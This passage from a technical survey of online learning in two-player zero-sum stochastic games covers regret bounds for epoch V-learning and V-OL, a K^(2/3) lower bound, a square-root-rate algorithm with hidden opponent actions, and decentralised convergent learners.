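If the opponent never changes, the first term vanishes, and setting η = 1/H gives an external regret bound of Õ(√(H⁵SAK)), which answers the question of Tian and colleagues. If C is larger, setting η = K^(1/3)/C^(2/3) makes the two terms equal, and the regret is Õ(√K + (CK)^(1/3)). The rate therefore stays √K as long as C is at most √K, and rises to K^(2/3) when C is of order K.

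### Restarting without knowing the opponent

This tuning requires the learner to know C in advance. C can also be large even when the opponent is easy to handle. Suppose each episode is one round of matching pennies, and the opponent shows heads with probability 0.9 in the first half of the run and 0.6 in the second. The second policy is more damaging to the learner, so every episode in the first half adds 0.3 to C. Over a million episodes C is 150,000, although a learner that restarted at the halfway point would have regret of order √K.

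Liu and colleagues therefore introduced a second measure, L, which is one more than the number of times the opponent switches policy. Their final algorithm needs neither C nor L, although it does take K as an input. It runs fresh copies of epoch V-learning one after another, in blocks:

- Block 1 has four copies with η = 1/H, followed by one copy with η = 1/(4H).
- Block 2 has 16 copies with η = 1/H, followed by one with η = 1/(16H).
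- Each later block has four times as many copies with η = 1/H, and the last copy's η is a quarter of its previous size, down to a minimum of S/K.

For each copy, the algorithm tracks the total difference between the estimated value of the starting state and the payoffs it collected. It ends the copy when this difference exceeds a threshold of the same order as the regret a restart adds, √(K/η). The algorithm can calculate both from what the learner sees.

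If the opponent hasn't switched during a copy with η = 1/H, then C is 0 for that copy, and the theorem keeps the difference below the threshold. So when such a copy ends early, the opponent has almost certainly switched at least once. The number of these copies is then at most about L, and their regret adds up to about √(LK). The last copy of each block works as a guess at C. If the guess was too low, the copy ends, and the next block tries a smaller η. The copies with η = 1/H add about as much regret to a block as its last copy does, so the algorithm gets the better of the two guarantees:

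Õ(min{√K + (CK)^(1/3), √(LK)})

For a million rounds of matching pennies, leaving out constants and logarithms, the two parts are:

| Opponent's probability of heads | C | L | √K + (CK)^(1/3) | √(LK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.9, then 0.6 from halfway | 150,000 | 2 | 6,300 | 1,400 |
| 0.6, but 0.9 in 1,000 scattered rounds | 300 | 2,001 | 1,700 | 45,000 |
| Alternates between 0.9 and 0.6 | 150,000 | 1,000,000 | 6,300 | 1,000,000 |

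C measures distance from the opponent's most damaging behaviour, not its usual one. If the opponent in the third row shows heads with probability 0.9 in most rounds but 0.6 in 1,000 scattered rounds, C rises from 300 to about 300,000.

An earlier algorithm for one-player problems that change over time also achieves a regret bound of order √(LK), under a more demanding measure of regret. But Liu and colleagues note that its bound becomes linear in K when the opponent keeps changing, while theirs never exceeds order K^(2/3).

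### Why the rate stalls at K^(2/3)

V-OL and the adaptive algorithm both have worst-case regret bounds of order K^(2/3), while the best known lower bound in February 2026 was still of order √K. In November, Liu and colleagues showed that for epoch V-learning with a fixed η, at least part of the gap comes from the algorithm, not the proofs.

The obstacle is that the learner's estimate of a later state's value lags behind changes in the opponent's behaviour. This is easiest to see with losses instead of payoffs. Suppose a two-step game runs for K = 10⁶ episodes. Every episode reaches the same state Z at the second step, where the learner has only one action. The opponent makes the learner's loss at Z equal to 0 in the first 990,000 episodes and 1 in each of the last 10,000.

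Suppose the learner estimates the cost of Z by the average over all visits and updates it every time. After j costly visits the average is

j/(990,000 + j)

which reaches only 0.01 by the end of the run. The bandit at the first step receives these averages as the cost of moving to Z. Over the last 10,000 episodes they add up to about 50, while the true loss is 10,000.

If another first-step action avoided Z, the bandit's guarantee would do little to make the bandit choose it. Over a million rounds, the guarantee already allows a shortfall of order 1,000, so an extra loss of 50 is negligible.

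A learner can shorten the lag by averaging over only the last W visits. After a change it then takes about W visits to catch up, which costs up to order W. But with so little memory, it also has to keep relearning which action is best. It loses about √W in each window, and there are K/W windows, so this costs K/√W in total. For a million episodes:

| W | Cost of lag | Cost of relearning |
|---|---|---|
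| 100 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 |

The best compromise is W = K^(2/3), which makes both terms K^(2/3). V-OL's best G gives a memory of K/(GH) = (SA)^(1/3)·K^(2/3), which is of the same order in K.

Liu and colleagues proved a lower bound based on this trade-off. For every K and every fixed η up to 1/2, there is a game with two steps and a few states and actions in which epoch V-learning has an expected Nash-value regret of at least K^(2/3)/192. The opponent plans its policies in advance and switches at most once. Because the game can depend on η, tuning η to the length of the run doesn't avoid the bound. The proof uses one game for small η and another for large η.

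If η is at most K^(−1/3), no epoch is longer than 4K^(2/3) visits, which is too short for the learner to identify a slightly worse action. The learner has three actions at the first step, and one of them is worse than the others by Δ = 1/(48K^(1/3)). The opponent plays a fixed but randomised policy, so the learner sees only noisy losses. Detecting a difference of Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² tries. For a million episodes, that is about 23 million tries, while an epoch has at most 40,000 visits. Because the bandit restarts in every epoch, it never gathers enough data to identify the worse action. Averaged over the three possible positions of the bad action, the learner picks it at least a quarter of the time, which adds at least ΔK/4 = K^(2/3)/192 to its regret.

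If η is larger than K^(−1/3), the problem is lag. One of the three first-step actions leads to a risky state, and the other two lead to a safe state where the loss is always zero. The risky state also has zero loss until the opponent switches, and a loss of 1 per visit afterwards. Before the switch, all three actions give the learner the same feedback, so the action it chooses most often, at least a third of the time, can be the one that leads to the risky state. After the switch, the learner's value estimate for the risky state stays at zero until that state's current epoch ends. Until then, the first-step bandit gets the same feedback as before and keeps visiting the risky state just as often.

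With the worst switching time, the resulting regret is at least ηK/90. Mao and colleagues' standard setting, η = 1/H, is 1/2 in a two-step game, which makes the bound K/180, or about 5,600 in a million episodes. So with that setting, regret against an arbitrary opponent can grow in proportion to K, as V-OL's bound with G = 1 allowed.

The theorem covers only epoch V-learning with an η fixed throughout the run. It doesn't apply to V-OL, whose memory fades gradually, or to the adaptive algorithm. The adaptive algorithm would do well in both games because the opponents there switch at most once, so L is at most 2 and the bound √(LK) is of order √K. Against an opponent who changes constantly, it still has only the K^(2/3) guarantee.

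Liu and colleagues nevertheless expect the same difficulty in any method that learns separately at each state and step. Each bandit gets its feedback from values that other parts of the algorithm update on their own schedule. When the opponent changes, these values can stop matching what the learner's policy actually loses over a whole episode, and nothing in V-learning directly corrects the mismatch. The same November paper gives an algorithm that controls this mismatch and reaches the √K rate, but it requires a very large amount of computation.

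## Reaching the square-root rate with hidden actions

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues closed the gap between K^(2/3) and √K. Their algorithm, which they developed with material help from OpenAI's GPT-6, never sees the opponent's actions. With high probability, its empirical Nash-value regret against any opponent is

Õ(H^(3/2)·S·√(AK))

In this bound, S counts the states of all H steps together, so a game with five steps and two states per step has S = 10. The bound doesn't depend on B, and the learner doesn't need to know which actions the opponent has. But the algorithm needs far too much computation to run, so the result shows only what a learner with unlimited computing power could achieve.

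### Fixed tables instead of moving estimates

V-learning stores one value estimate per state, and that estimate lags when the opponent changes. The new algorithm instead starts with a huge collection of candidate tables, each containing a fixed prediction of the future payoff from every state. The learner only changes how much weight it gives to each table.

Liu and colleagues write the game in terms of losses, where a loss is 1 minus the payoff, so the argument carries over to payoffs. They also divide all amounts by H, so an episode's total is at most 1. For a state at step h, a table's entry is then a multiple of 1/(HK) between 0 and (H − h + 1)/H, the largest possible total over the remaining steps. At the first step, every table has the entry 1. The collection contains every such table, so one of them is within 1/K of the true values at all later states.

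The learner keeps three sets of numbers:

- A global weight w(v) for each table v. These weights add up to 1.
- A policy for each pair of a table and a state, which it learns as if that table were correct.
- Mixing weights q(v | s), which it recomputes before each episode. In state s, the learner draws a table from q(· | s) and then an action from that table's policy.

### Charging a table for its predictions

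Suppose the learner moves from s to s′ and receives a payoff r. If u(s) is the table's entry for s, the learner charges the table

u(s) − [r/H + u(s′)]

with u = 0 after the last step. The charge is positive if the prediction for s was too high. If the learner followed a single table for a whole episode, the later predictions would cancel and the charges would add up to 1 − (total payoff)/H, which is the share of the maximum payoff that the learner missed.

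A table with low entries still incurs charges, because its first entry is always 1. Low predictions for the second step make the first charge large. Raising them reduces that charge but leads to later charges if the payoffs don't arrive.

The table with the true Nash values does well under this rule. Its expected charge is at most 1 − V*/H at the first step. At every later state the expected charge is zero or negative, because the equilibrium policy earns at least the predicted value on average, whatever the opponent does. The total is therefore at most the payoff an equilibrium player would miss in the worst case, which is the benchmark in Nash-value regret.

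After each episode, the learner updates weights and policies together by online mirror descent, which lowers the charges while keeping the new numbers close to the old ones. The update amounts to two exponential-weights rules with a learning rate λ:

1. In each visited state, for each table, multiply the probability of every action by exp(−λ × its charge). Record the sum of the results, then rescale them to add up to 1.
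2. Multiply the table's global weight by the geometric mean of its H recorded sums, then rescale the global weights.

### Why the mixing weights differ from state to state

The simplest choice would be to set the mixing weights equal to the global weights in every state. This fails because the opponent can influence which table's prediction matters. Take a two-step game in which the second step is in either North or South, and suppose only two tables have any weight:

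| Table | Global weight | Prediction for North | Prediction for South | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | a |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | b |

The opponent's hidden move makes action a lead to North and action b lead to South. The learner earns nothing in either step, so it misses the whole payoff, a loss of 1. The average charge at the first step is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. At the second step, the average prediction under the global weights is 0.05 in North and 0.45 in South. Since the learner reaches North with probability 0.1, the average charge there is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.41. The two charges total 0.91, so 0.09 of the loss never enters the learner's feedback. An error of this size in every episode would allow regret to grow in proportion to K.

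Liu and colleagues call this gap the drift. It arises because the learner went North based on table 1's prediction, but then judged North by an average that mostly reflects table 2. If the learner uses only table 1 in North and only table 2 in South, the charges add up to 1 and the drift is zero.

Following one table in a state has a cost, though. The global update averages over w, while the learner acted according to q, so each charge has to be multiplied by q(v | s)/w(v) for the averages to agree. In North, table 1's charge is multiplied by 10. Large multipliers make the updates erratic, and the regret bound for mirror descent includes λ times the average squared charge. In each visited state this is at most λ·Σ q(v | s)²/w(v), which is 10λ in North and about 1.1λ in South. For λ = 0.01, the two choices compare as follows:

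| Weights used in North and South | Drift | Variance cost over both steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global weights | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Table 1 in North, table 2 in South | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The rare table adds little variance on average because the learner seldom reaches the state where it relies on that table. If the opponent made both actions lead to North, the variance term would rise to 0.11, but the drift would be −0.45. Table 2 would have incurred a full penalty for predicting nothing in North, and the learner would be using the higher prediction there.

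The algorithm works backwards from the last step, choosing the mixing weights that minimise drift plus the variance term under the worst possible transition probabilities. It considers all transition probabilities because the opponent may have actions that it has never used. At the first step, the mixing weights must equal the global weights, which keeps the correct table's charge there at the benchmark.

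### Why the total is at most 2Sλ

Liu and colleagues first prove the result for a simplified version, in which the learner finds out after each step what every action would have earned on average. In that version, suitable mixing weights keep the sum of the drift and the variance term to at most 2Sλ per episode if λ is at most 1/(2S).

The proof considers a simple way of choosing the weights. In each state, the learner picks a group of tables and uses their global weights, rescaled to add up to 1. If the group's total global weight is m, the variance cost is λ/m. A small group can consist of the tables with the highest predictions, which prevents drift, while a large group has a low variance cost. The learner picks the group with the highest score, where

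score = average prediction − 2λ/m

In North, with λ = 0.01, table 1 alone scores 0.5 − 0.02/0.1 = 0.3, and the two tables together score 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. The best score is therefore 0.3.

The opponent gains when it brings the learner to a state on the strength of a prediction above the best score there. But every group scores at most the best score, and rearranging that inequality gives

Σ w(v) × (prediction of v − best score) ≤ 2λ

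where the sum can run over any group, including all the tables whose predictions exceed the best score. In North only table 1 does, by 0.2, and 0.1 × 0.2 is exactly 0.02. Each later state therefore adds at most 2λ to what the opponent can gain, and the variance cost at the first step is λ. Carrying these excesses back from the last step gives a total of at most 2Sλ. The algorithm minimises over all permitted mixing weights, including these groups, so it does at least as well.

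### From 2Sλ to the square root

If N is the number of tables, the simplified version satisfies

E[Nash-value regret]/H ≤ S·(log N + log A)/λ + 2SλK

The first term is the regret from searching for the right table and policy when all of them start with equal weight. Both terms are of order √K when λ is of order 1/√K, so they double when K quadruples.

The regret depends on the number of tables N only through log N, which is at most S·log(HK + 1), so the algorithm can use a very large collection. With S = 10, H = 5 and K = 10,000, there are up to about 10^47 tables, but log N is at most about 108. Substituting S·log(HK + 1) for log N gives a simplified regret of Õ(H·S^(3/2)·√K).

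In the real game, the learner sees the result of only the action it took, so the full algorithm estimates the other results by importance weighting with implicit exploration. This raises the limit from 2Sλ to 2(A + 1)Sλ. The full algorithm also moves the global weights faster, because it takes the geometric mean over the H states visited in the episode, while the simplified version takes it over all S states, most of which contributed nothing. With both changes, the bound is Õ(H^(3/2)·S·√(AK)).

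The same proof covers the stronger empirical benchmark. The correct table then contains the empirical values, which the benchmark's best policy achieves against everything the opponent actually played. We can compute this table only after the run is over, but the proof still applies because the high-probability bound holds for all tables and policies at once.

For S = 10, H = 5, A = 2 and a failure probability of 5%, the explicit bound after 10,000 episodes is about 200,000, which is four times the largest possible loss, HK. It falls below HK after about 210,000 episodes.

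The dependence on K and A is the best possible, up to logarithms. The one-player lower bound is Ω(H√(SAK)) when S counts the states of all steps, which leaves a gap of a factor of √(HS), or about 7 in this example. Liu and colleagues don't know whether a better algorithm or a better lower bound will close it.

### The cost of running it

The algorithm stores numbers for every table, state and action, and its computing time over K episodes is of order S²·K·N^(7/2), ignoring logarithms, where N is the number of tables. N is at most (HK + 1)^S, which is about 10^47 for S = 10, H = 5 and K = 10,000. This bound overstates N because first-step entries are fixed and later ones have smaller ranges. With two states per step, the exact number is about 6 × 10^34, still far too many tables to store.

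The computation is impractical even for a tiny game. With one state at the first step, two at the second and 1,000 episodes, there are about a million tables. The formula then gives about 10^25 operations, which would take more than three months on a machine that performs 10^18 operations per second.

A coarser grid would reduce the number of tables, but that number would still grow exponentially with S. The proof rounds the true values up to the grid, and a spacing of 1/(H√K) would add only about H√K to the regret. In the five-step game, this spacing would reduce the number of tables to about 6 × 10^18.

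Appel and Kosoy's earlier algorithm, which achieves Õ(H√(S³AK)) regret against the weaker turn-based benchmark, isn't computationally efficient either. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could reach the √K rate, and Liu and colleagues pose the same question for simultaneous moves.

Someone running a learner would therefore still use V-OL or the adaptive version of epoch V-learning, despite their K^(2/3) rate. In large games, V-OL also has the smaller bound until the number of episodes is very large. With 1,000 states per step, ten actions and H = 20, the new bound becomes smaller only after about 8 × 10^16 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

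### Games that never restart

No one seems to have published a regret bound for average-reward games with hidden actions. Cravic and colleagues prove the T^(2/3) rate of DONQ-learning only for visible actions. But the episodic theorems imply a bound if the learner divides the run into blocks of H steps and treats each block as an episode. Each block begins in the state where the last one ended. The theorems for both V-OL and the new algorithm still apply, because they hold even if an adversary chooses the starting state of every episode.

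The regret over T steps has two parts:

- **The cost of cutting.** An optimal policy for the endless game falls at most sp(h*) ≤ D short of J*·H in any H steps, so the value of a block does too. Over T/H blocks this adds up to at most DT/H, the same error as in the UCSG proof of Wei and colleagues.
- **The cost of learning.** This is the episodic Nash-value regret over K = T/H episodes, plus random variation in the payoffs of order √(HT), which is small by comparison.

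In the two-state game, the actual loss is at most 1/4 per block, compared with a bound of D = 2. The loss occurs because a learner at the end of a block ignores which state the next block will start in.

Longer blocks reduce the cost of cutting but make learning slower. From this point on, S is the number of states in the original game. The new algorithm treats the same state at different steps of a block as different states, so its state count is HS. Its regret is then of order

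H^(3/2)·HS·√(A·T/H) = H²S√(AT)

This equals DT/H when H = (D/(S√A))^(1/3)·T^(1/6), and the total regret is

Õ(D^(2/3)·S^(1/3)·A^(1/6)·T^(5/6))

The state count in V-OL's bound is already per step, so its regret over T/H blocks is of order H^(4/3)·(SA)^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The best block length is H = (D³T/(SA))^(1/7), which gives

Õ(D^(4/7)·(SA)^(1/7)·T^(6/7))

A learner that doesn't know D can choose a block length that doesn't depend on it. For example, the new algorithm with H = T^(1/6) has regret of order (D + S√A)·T^(5/6).

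These rates are slow. The following table gives the bounds for the two-state game as a share of J*·T, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Steps | New algorithm in blocks | V-OL in blocks | DONQ-learning, which sees the opponent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 180% | 201% | 16% |
| 10¹² | 18% | 28% | 0.16% |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.8% | 3.9% | 0.0016% |

Only V-OL is practical here. For 10¹² steps of the two-state game, the new algorithm's best block length is about 89, and its grid could have more than 10^2,000 tables.

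Much of the loss comes from dividing play into blocks. Even an episodic algorithm that matched the lower bound H√(SAK) exactly would have regret of order H√(SAT) with HS states and T/H episodes. Balancing this against DT/H gives a block length of order T^(1/4) and regret of order T^(3/4). *Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) reaches the same T^(3/4) rate by dividing a one-player problem into episodes.

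To do better, a learner has to use the fact that the rules are the same at every step of a block. UCSG does this by pooling all its data on each combination of state and both players' actions. *A Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Unknown Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2021) attributes the remaining T^(2/3) rate only to the blocks in its proof. With hidden actions, the learner can't pool data this way.

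### Opponents who react within a block

Both theorems assume that the opponent commits to a Markov policy at the start of each episode. It may base that policy on all earlier episodes, but it can't change it before the episode ends. In a never-ending game, the opponent doesn't have to keep one Markov policy throughout each of the learner's blocks. For instance, its play in a state could depend on whether the learner has just shown heads twice. The theorems as stated don't cover such an opponent, so the rates T^(5/6) and T^(6/7) are proved only for opponents that keep a fixed Markov policy within each block.

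The proof for the new algorithm seems to extend to the general case, for three reasons:

- The limit on drift and variance already allows for the worst transition probabilities in every state. The learner's mix in a state doesn't depend on how play got there, so an opponent who remembers the path can't do more damage than one who doesn't.
- The equilibrium policy earns at least the value of a state against any mix of actions, including one that depends on the path. The correct table's expected charges at later states therefore remain zero or negative.
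- The estimates of what other actions would have earned are analysed one step at a time, given everything that has happened so far.

The empirical benchmark would need a new definition, because it compares the learner with a list of Markov policies. This doesn't matter here, since the average-reward objective uses only the Nash benchmark. V-OL's proof probably extends in a similar way, because each of its bandits already faces an adversary who can behave differently on every visit. Neither extension appears in the published proofs, so someone would have to check both in full before relying on these rates.

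Appel and Kosoy's theorem does allow the opponent to react within an episode. Combined with this theorem, the same division into blocks gives regret of order T^(5/6) or better, but only against their turn-based benchmark, which is too low when the players move simultaneously.

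## When both players learn independently

The regret bounds so far hold against any opponent, including one that runs a learning algorithm. When both players have such bounds, their average payoff ends up close to the value of the game, but their policies can stay far from an equilibrium. Researchers have therefore designed other algorithms whose estimates or policies converge when both players use them, though most of these have weaker guarantees against other opponents.

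### What two regret bounds guarantee

The opponent wants to keep the learner's payoff low, so its Nash-value regret is the learner's total payoff minus J*·T, which is exactly the learner's regret with the sign reversed. If the learner's regret is at most R₁ and the opponent's is at most R₂, then

J* − R₁/T ≤ average payoff ≤ J* + R₂/T

If both players' regret bounds grow more slowly than T, the average payoff converges to J*. If both regrets are at most 10,000 after a million steps of the two-state game, the average payoff lies between 0.24 and 0.26.

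This does not imply that the policies are near equilibrium. Suppose that in matching pennies the learner earns 1 for each match and always shows heads, while the opponent alternates between heads and tails. Over 1,000 rounds the learner earns 500, which is the value of the game, so both players have zero Nash-value regret. But if the opponent switched to tails for good, the learner would earn nothing from then on. A learner with a regret bound against every opponent would have to change its policy soon after that switch, but until then the bound allows it to keep showing heads.

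### Averaging past policies

In a matrix game, low external regret for both players does lead to an equilibrium. Let G(x, y) be the learner's expected payoff when the players use the mixed actions x and y, and let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the mixed actions they used over T rounds. A fixed x earns as much on average against the opponent's actual sequence as it would against ȳ, because G is linear in y. If v is the average payoff and each player's external regret is at most R, then

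max over x of G(x, ȳ) ≤ v + R/T

min over y of G(x̄, y) ≥ v − R/T

The difference between the two left-hand sides is the duality gap, the total amount the players could gain by deviating from x̄ and ȳ. It is at most 2R/T, so a regret of 1,000 in a million rounds gives a gap of at most 0.002. In the example above, the gap is 1/2 because the opponent could have shown tails every time, which gives it an external regret of 500.

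Averaging policies state by state fails in a stochastic game because a policy's payoff depends on products of probabilities from different states. Suppose an episode starts in a hall with two doors. The learner earns 1 by pressing the left button in the left room or the right button in the right room. Always choosing left or always choosing right earns 1, but averaging these two policies gives one that chooses at random everywhere and earns 1/2 on average. Weighting each policy by how often it visited a state would fix this example, but in a game those visits also depend on the opponent, so weights that suit one opponent are wrong for another. The general reason, given in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2021), is that the problem is neither convex nor concave in the space of policies.

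The players can instead mix policies by drawing one past policy before each episode and following it to the end. After self-play, V-learning produces a refined version of this mixture, which is not a Markov policy and whose description grows with the length of training.

### Convergent and rational learners

The players can avoid storing past policies only if their current policies approach an equilibrium. An algorithm is called convergent if this happens whenever both players use it, and rational if it learns a best response to any opponent whose policy converges.

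Wei, Lee and colleagues argue that convergence implies rationality for a learner that sees only states and its own payoffs. Such a learner cannot distinguish an opponent with a fixed policy from one who has only one action, and in a game where the opponent has one action, an equilibrium policy is a best response.

Neither property protects the learner from an opponent who keeps changing, as fictitious play shows. In fictitious play, each player assumes that the opponent will repeat its past action frequencies and plays a best response to them. Ozdaglar and colleagues recall that the method is rational and that, when both players use it in a zero-sum matrix game, these frequencies converge to an equilibrium. But a learner who uses it in matching pennies, showing heads when the counts are tied, loses every round to an opponent who alternates tails and heads, starting with tails. The learner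 shows heads in the first round and loses. It has now seen one tails, so it shows tails and loses to heads. The counts are tied again, and the cycle repeats. Over 1,000 rounds the learner earns nothing and has a regret of 500.

The algorithms below randomise, so this simple pattern would not beat them every time. But their convergence theorems don't rule out a cleverer one.

### Decentralised Q-learning on two timescales

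Fictitious play doesn't carry over directly to stochastic games, because the matrix game in each state depends on the values of later states, and those change as the players learn. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by making the values change slowly. Each player sees the state and its own payoff, and needs to know the discount factor and a limit on the size of the payoffs, but not that the game is zero-sum or that there is an opponent.

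A player stores a value v(s) for each state and an estimate q(s, a) for each of its own actions. At each step:

1. It draws an action from a smoothed best response, which is the exponential-weights rule applied to the estimates q(s, ·). A parameter called the temperature sets how strongly the rule favours the highest estimate, and a lower temperature makes the preference stronger.
2. It moves q(s, a) part of the way towards the payoff plus γ·v(s′). The step size is divided by the probability of the action, up to a limit of 1, so that rarely played actions learn as fast on average as common ones.
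3. It moves v(s) a much smaller part of the way towards the average of q(s, ·) under its policy.

Since v hardly changes, the players repeatedly play almost the same matrix game in each state and have time to approach its equilibrium. The slow updates of v then act like the rounds of Shapley's method.

Sayin and colleagues prove convergence with probability 1 but give no rate. In *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023) point out that the proof covers the value estimates but not the policies, which may still cycle. They also say the algorithm needs an assumption about the game's transitions. The algorithm updates only the states it visits, so it can't learn the value of a state that play stops reaching.

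Donmez and colleagues later developed a related method in which each player keeps two estimates, a fast one that reacts to payoffs and a slow one that approximates long-run values. The method converges to approximate equilibria in zero-sum games and in games where any number of players share the same payoff.

### Optimistic gradient steps

Wei, Lee and colleagues were the first to prove a rate at which the players' current policies approach equilibrium in this setting. In plain gradient play, each player shifts its probabilities in the direction that would have improved its last result. In matching pennies, suppose the learner shows heads with probability p and the opponent with probability q. Each step raises p by η(q − 1/2) and lowers q by η(p − 1/2), where η is the learning rate. The policies circle the equilibrium, p = q = 1/2, and drift away from it. Starting from p = 0.6 and q = 0.5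 with η = 0.1, their distance from equilibrium grows from 0.1 to 0.16 in 100 steps.

In the optimistic version, a player makes this move, then repeats it as a prediction of the next one. It plays the resulting policy but starts its next update from the point the first move reached. From the same start, the distance falls to about 0.06 after 100 steps and 0.0006 after 1,000.

For stochastic games, each state runs its own copy of this method, and a slowly updated value estimate keeps the matrix game in each state stable. Averaged over T iterations, the duality gap is at most of order

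S·M²/(η√T)

plus a term for errors in the estimated gradients. The theorem requires a tiny learning rate, at most 10⁻⁴·√(1/(S·M⁵)). In the two-state game with M = 10 this is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the bound falls below 10, the total payoff at stake, only after about 8 × 10¹⁵ iterations, ignoring constants and logarithms. A second theorem bounds the distance between the final policies and the set of equilibria. It has a faster rate in T but a constant that depends on the game and can be very large.

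An iteration can also take many steps. The players don't see each other's actions, so they estimate the gradients by holding their policies fixed for a while and recording payoffs. They have to do this at the same time, and Cai and colleagues note that they need prior knowledge, such as how long play can take to return to a state. Play must also be able to get from any state to any other under every pair of stationary policies, which rules out the two-state game.

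### Rates without coordination

Cai and colleagues removed the need for coordination and prior knowledge. In a matrix game, each player runs a bandit algorithm with importance weighting and adds to the estimated losses a small term that favours rarely played actions. This term pulls the policies towards uniform play and stops them from cycling. It shrinks over time, and so does the error it introduces. With high probability, the duality gap of the current policies is of order t^(−1/8) after t rounds.

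For stochastic games, they prove that the gap of the current policies shrinks at a rate just below t^(−1/9) if every pair of policies keeps visiting every state. Without any condition on the game, they prove only what they call path convergence, at a rate of t^(−1/10). Path convergence measures how far the players' action probabilities were from equilibrium in the states they visited, assuming that both would play optimally from the next step on. Policies may still be poor in states the players rarely visit.

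Later work has achieved a much faster rate for matrix games. The 2025 paper *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* starts from the fact that averages converge quickly, and has each player play the running average of another algorithm's policies. That algorithm needs the expected payoffs against the opponent's unaveraged mixed action in each round. If the players saw the expected payoff of every action, they could calculate these for round t as t times the payoffs against the opponent's average after t rounds, minus t − 1 times the payoffs against its average one round earlier. Players who see only one payoff per round cannot do this calculation, so they have to estimate the payoffs of all their actions, which slows them down.

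*The Harder Path* (2026) proves that when players see only their own payoffs, the error of their current policies can't in general shrink faster than T^(−1/4), and it gives a method that reaches this rate. The error of their average policies can shrink faster, like T^(−1/2). Learning is hard because a player near equilibrium gives its opponent little information. If the opponent in matching pennies shows heads with probability 0.51, the learner's two actions earn 0.51 and 0.49 on average, and it takes around 2,500 rounds to tell them apart. At 0.501 it takes around 250,000. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with $\tilde{O}\!\left(T^{-1/4}\right)$ Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) reaches the same rate in a larger class of one-state games.

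The exponents make a large difference in practice. Ignoring constants, the number of steps needed is:

| Result | Rate | For a gap of 0.1 | For a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages in a matrix game | T^(−1/2) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Current policies in a matrix game, best possible | T^(−1/4) | 10,000 | 10⁸ |
| Cai and colleagues, matrix game | T^(−1/8) | 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| Cai and colleagues, all states visited | about T^(−1/9) | 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ |
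| Cai and colleagues, any stochastic game (path convergence) | T^(−1/10) | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |

The matrix-game algorithm of Cai and colleagues also gives a player average regret of order t^(−1/8) against any opponent, even one who doesn't use the algorithm. Over a million rounds, this allows a total regret of about 178,000, compared with about 1,000 for an ordinary bandit algorithm. Their rates for stochastic games apply only when both players use the algorithm.

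### Smoothed best responses with a sample bound

*Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* keeps the update rules close to those of decentralised Q-learning but adds a bound on the number of samples. In the inner loop of its algorithm, VI-SBR, the state values stay fixed while each player gradually moves its policy towards a smoothed best response. In the outer loop, each player replaces its state values with its new estimates, then runs the inner loop again.

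Two independent learners keep separate value estimates, which needn't be exact opposites of each other, so the matrix games they play during learning aren't exactly zero-sum. The paper's proof deals with this by showing that the mismatch shrinks by a factor of γ in each outer round, apart from that round's estimation errors.

A second problem is that smoothing makes the number of samples grow exponentially as the target gap shrinks. A smoothed best response differs from an exact one, so a small gap requires a low temperature, which gives almost no probability to an action that looks bad. In a matrix game with two actions and a target gap of 0.1, the guaranteed minimum probability is about 10⁻²⁴. Mixing a little uniform play into each player's response fixes this, and the players find an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which the gap is at most ε in expectation, after Õ(ε⁻⁸) samples.

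This notation hides the effect of the discount. Solving the theorem's bound for the number of steps, and keeping only M and ε, gives M²⁸/ε⁸. With M = 10 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible total payoff), that is 10²⁸ steps. The paper describes its rate against a fixed opponent as far from tight, and real runs may be much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a good policy within any practical number of steps.

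All four methods show a player only the state and its own payoff. They differ in what else they need and what they guarantee:

| Method | Also needed | Condition on the game | If both players use it | Against another opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised Q-learning | A limit on payoffs | Play keeps returning to every state | Values converge, with no rate | Best response if the opponent's policy settles |
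| Optimistic gradient | A shared schedule and a limit on return times | Every pair of stationary policies connects all states | Average gap of order T^(−1/2) over T iterations, plus estimation error | Best response to a stationary policy |
| Cai and colleagues | Nothing | The same, or none for path convergence | About t^(−1/9), or t^(−1/10) for path convergence | Best response if the opponent's policy settles; a regret bound in matrix games |
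| VI-SBR with exploration | Shared loop lengths, step sizes set for ε | Every pair of deterministic policies connects all states, without fixed cycles | ε-Nash equilibrium after Õ(ε⁻⁸) samples | Best response to a stationary policy |

A low-regret learner such as DONQ-learning, by contrast, keeps its average payoff near or above J* whatever the opponent does. But it may never learn to exploit a weak opponent, and its final policy is not guaranteed to be safe.

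### Hardness when the players' interests can overlap

In a general-sum game, one player's gain needn't be the other's loss. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, asked whether some efficient algorithm gives every player low external regret when all of them run it. The benchmark includes policies that use the whole history. They proved three negative results:

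- With two players who use Markov policies, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this unless PPAD = P. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player matrix game, and few researchers expect it to have polynomial-time algorithms.
- With three players, the same holds for history-dependent policies, under a slightly stronger assumption.
- If the game is unknown, any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of players, whatever its computing power.

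These results also rule out a central program that controls everyone, as long as the players randomise separately in each episode.

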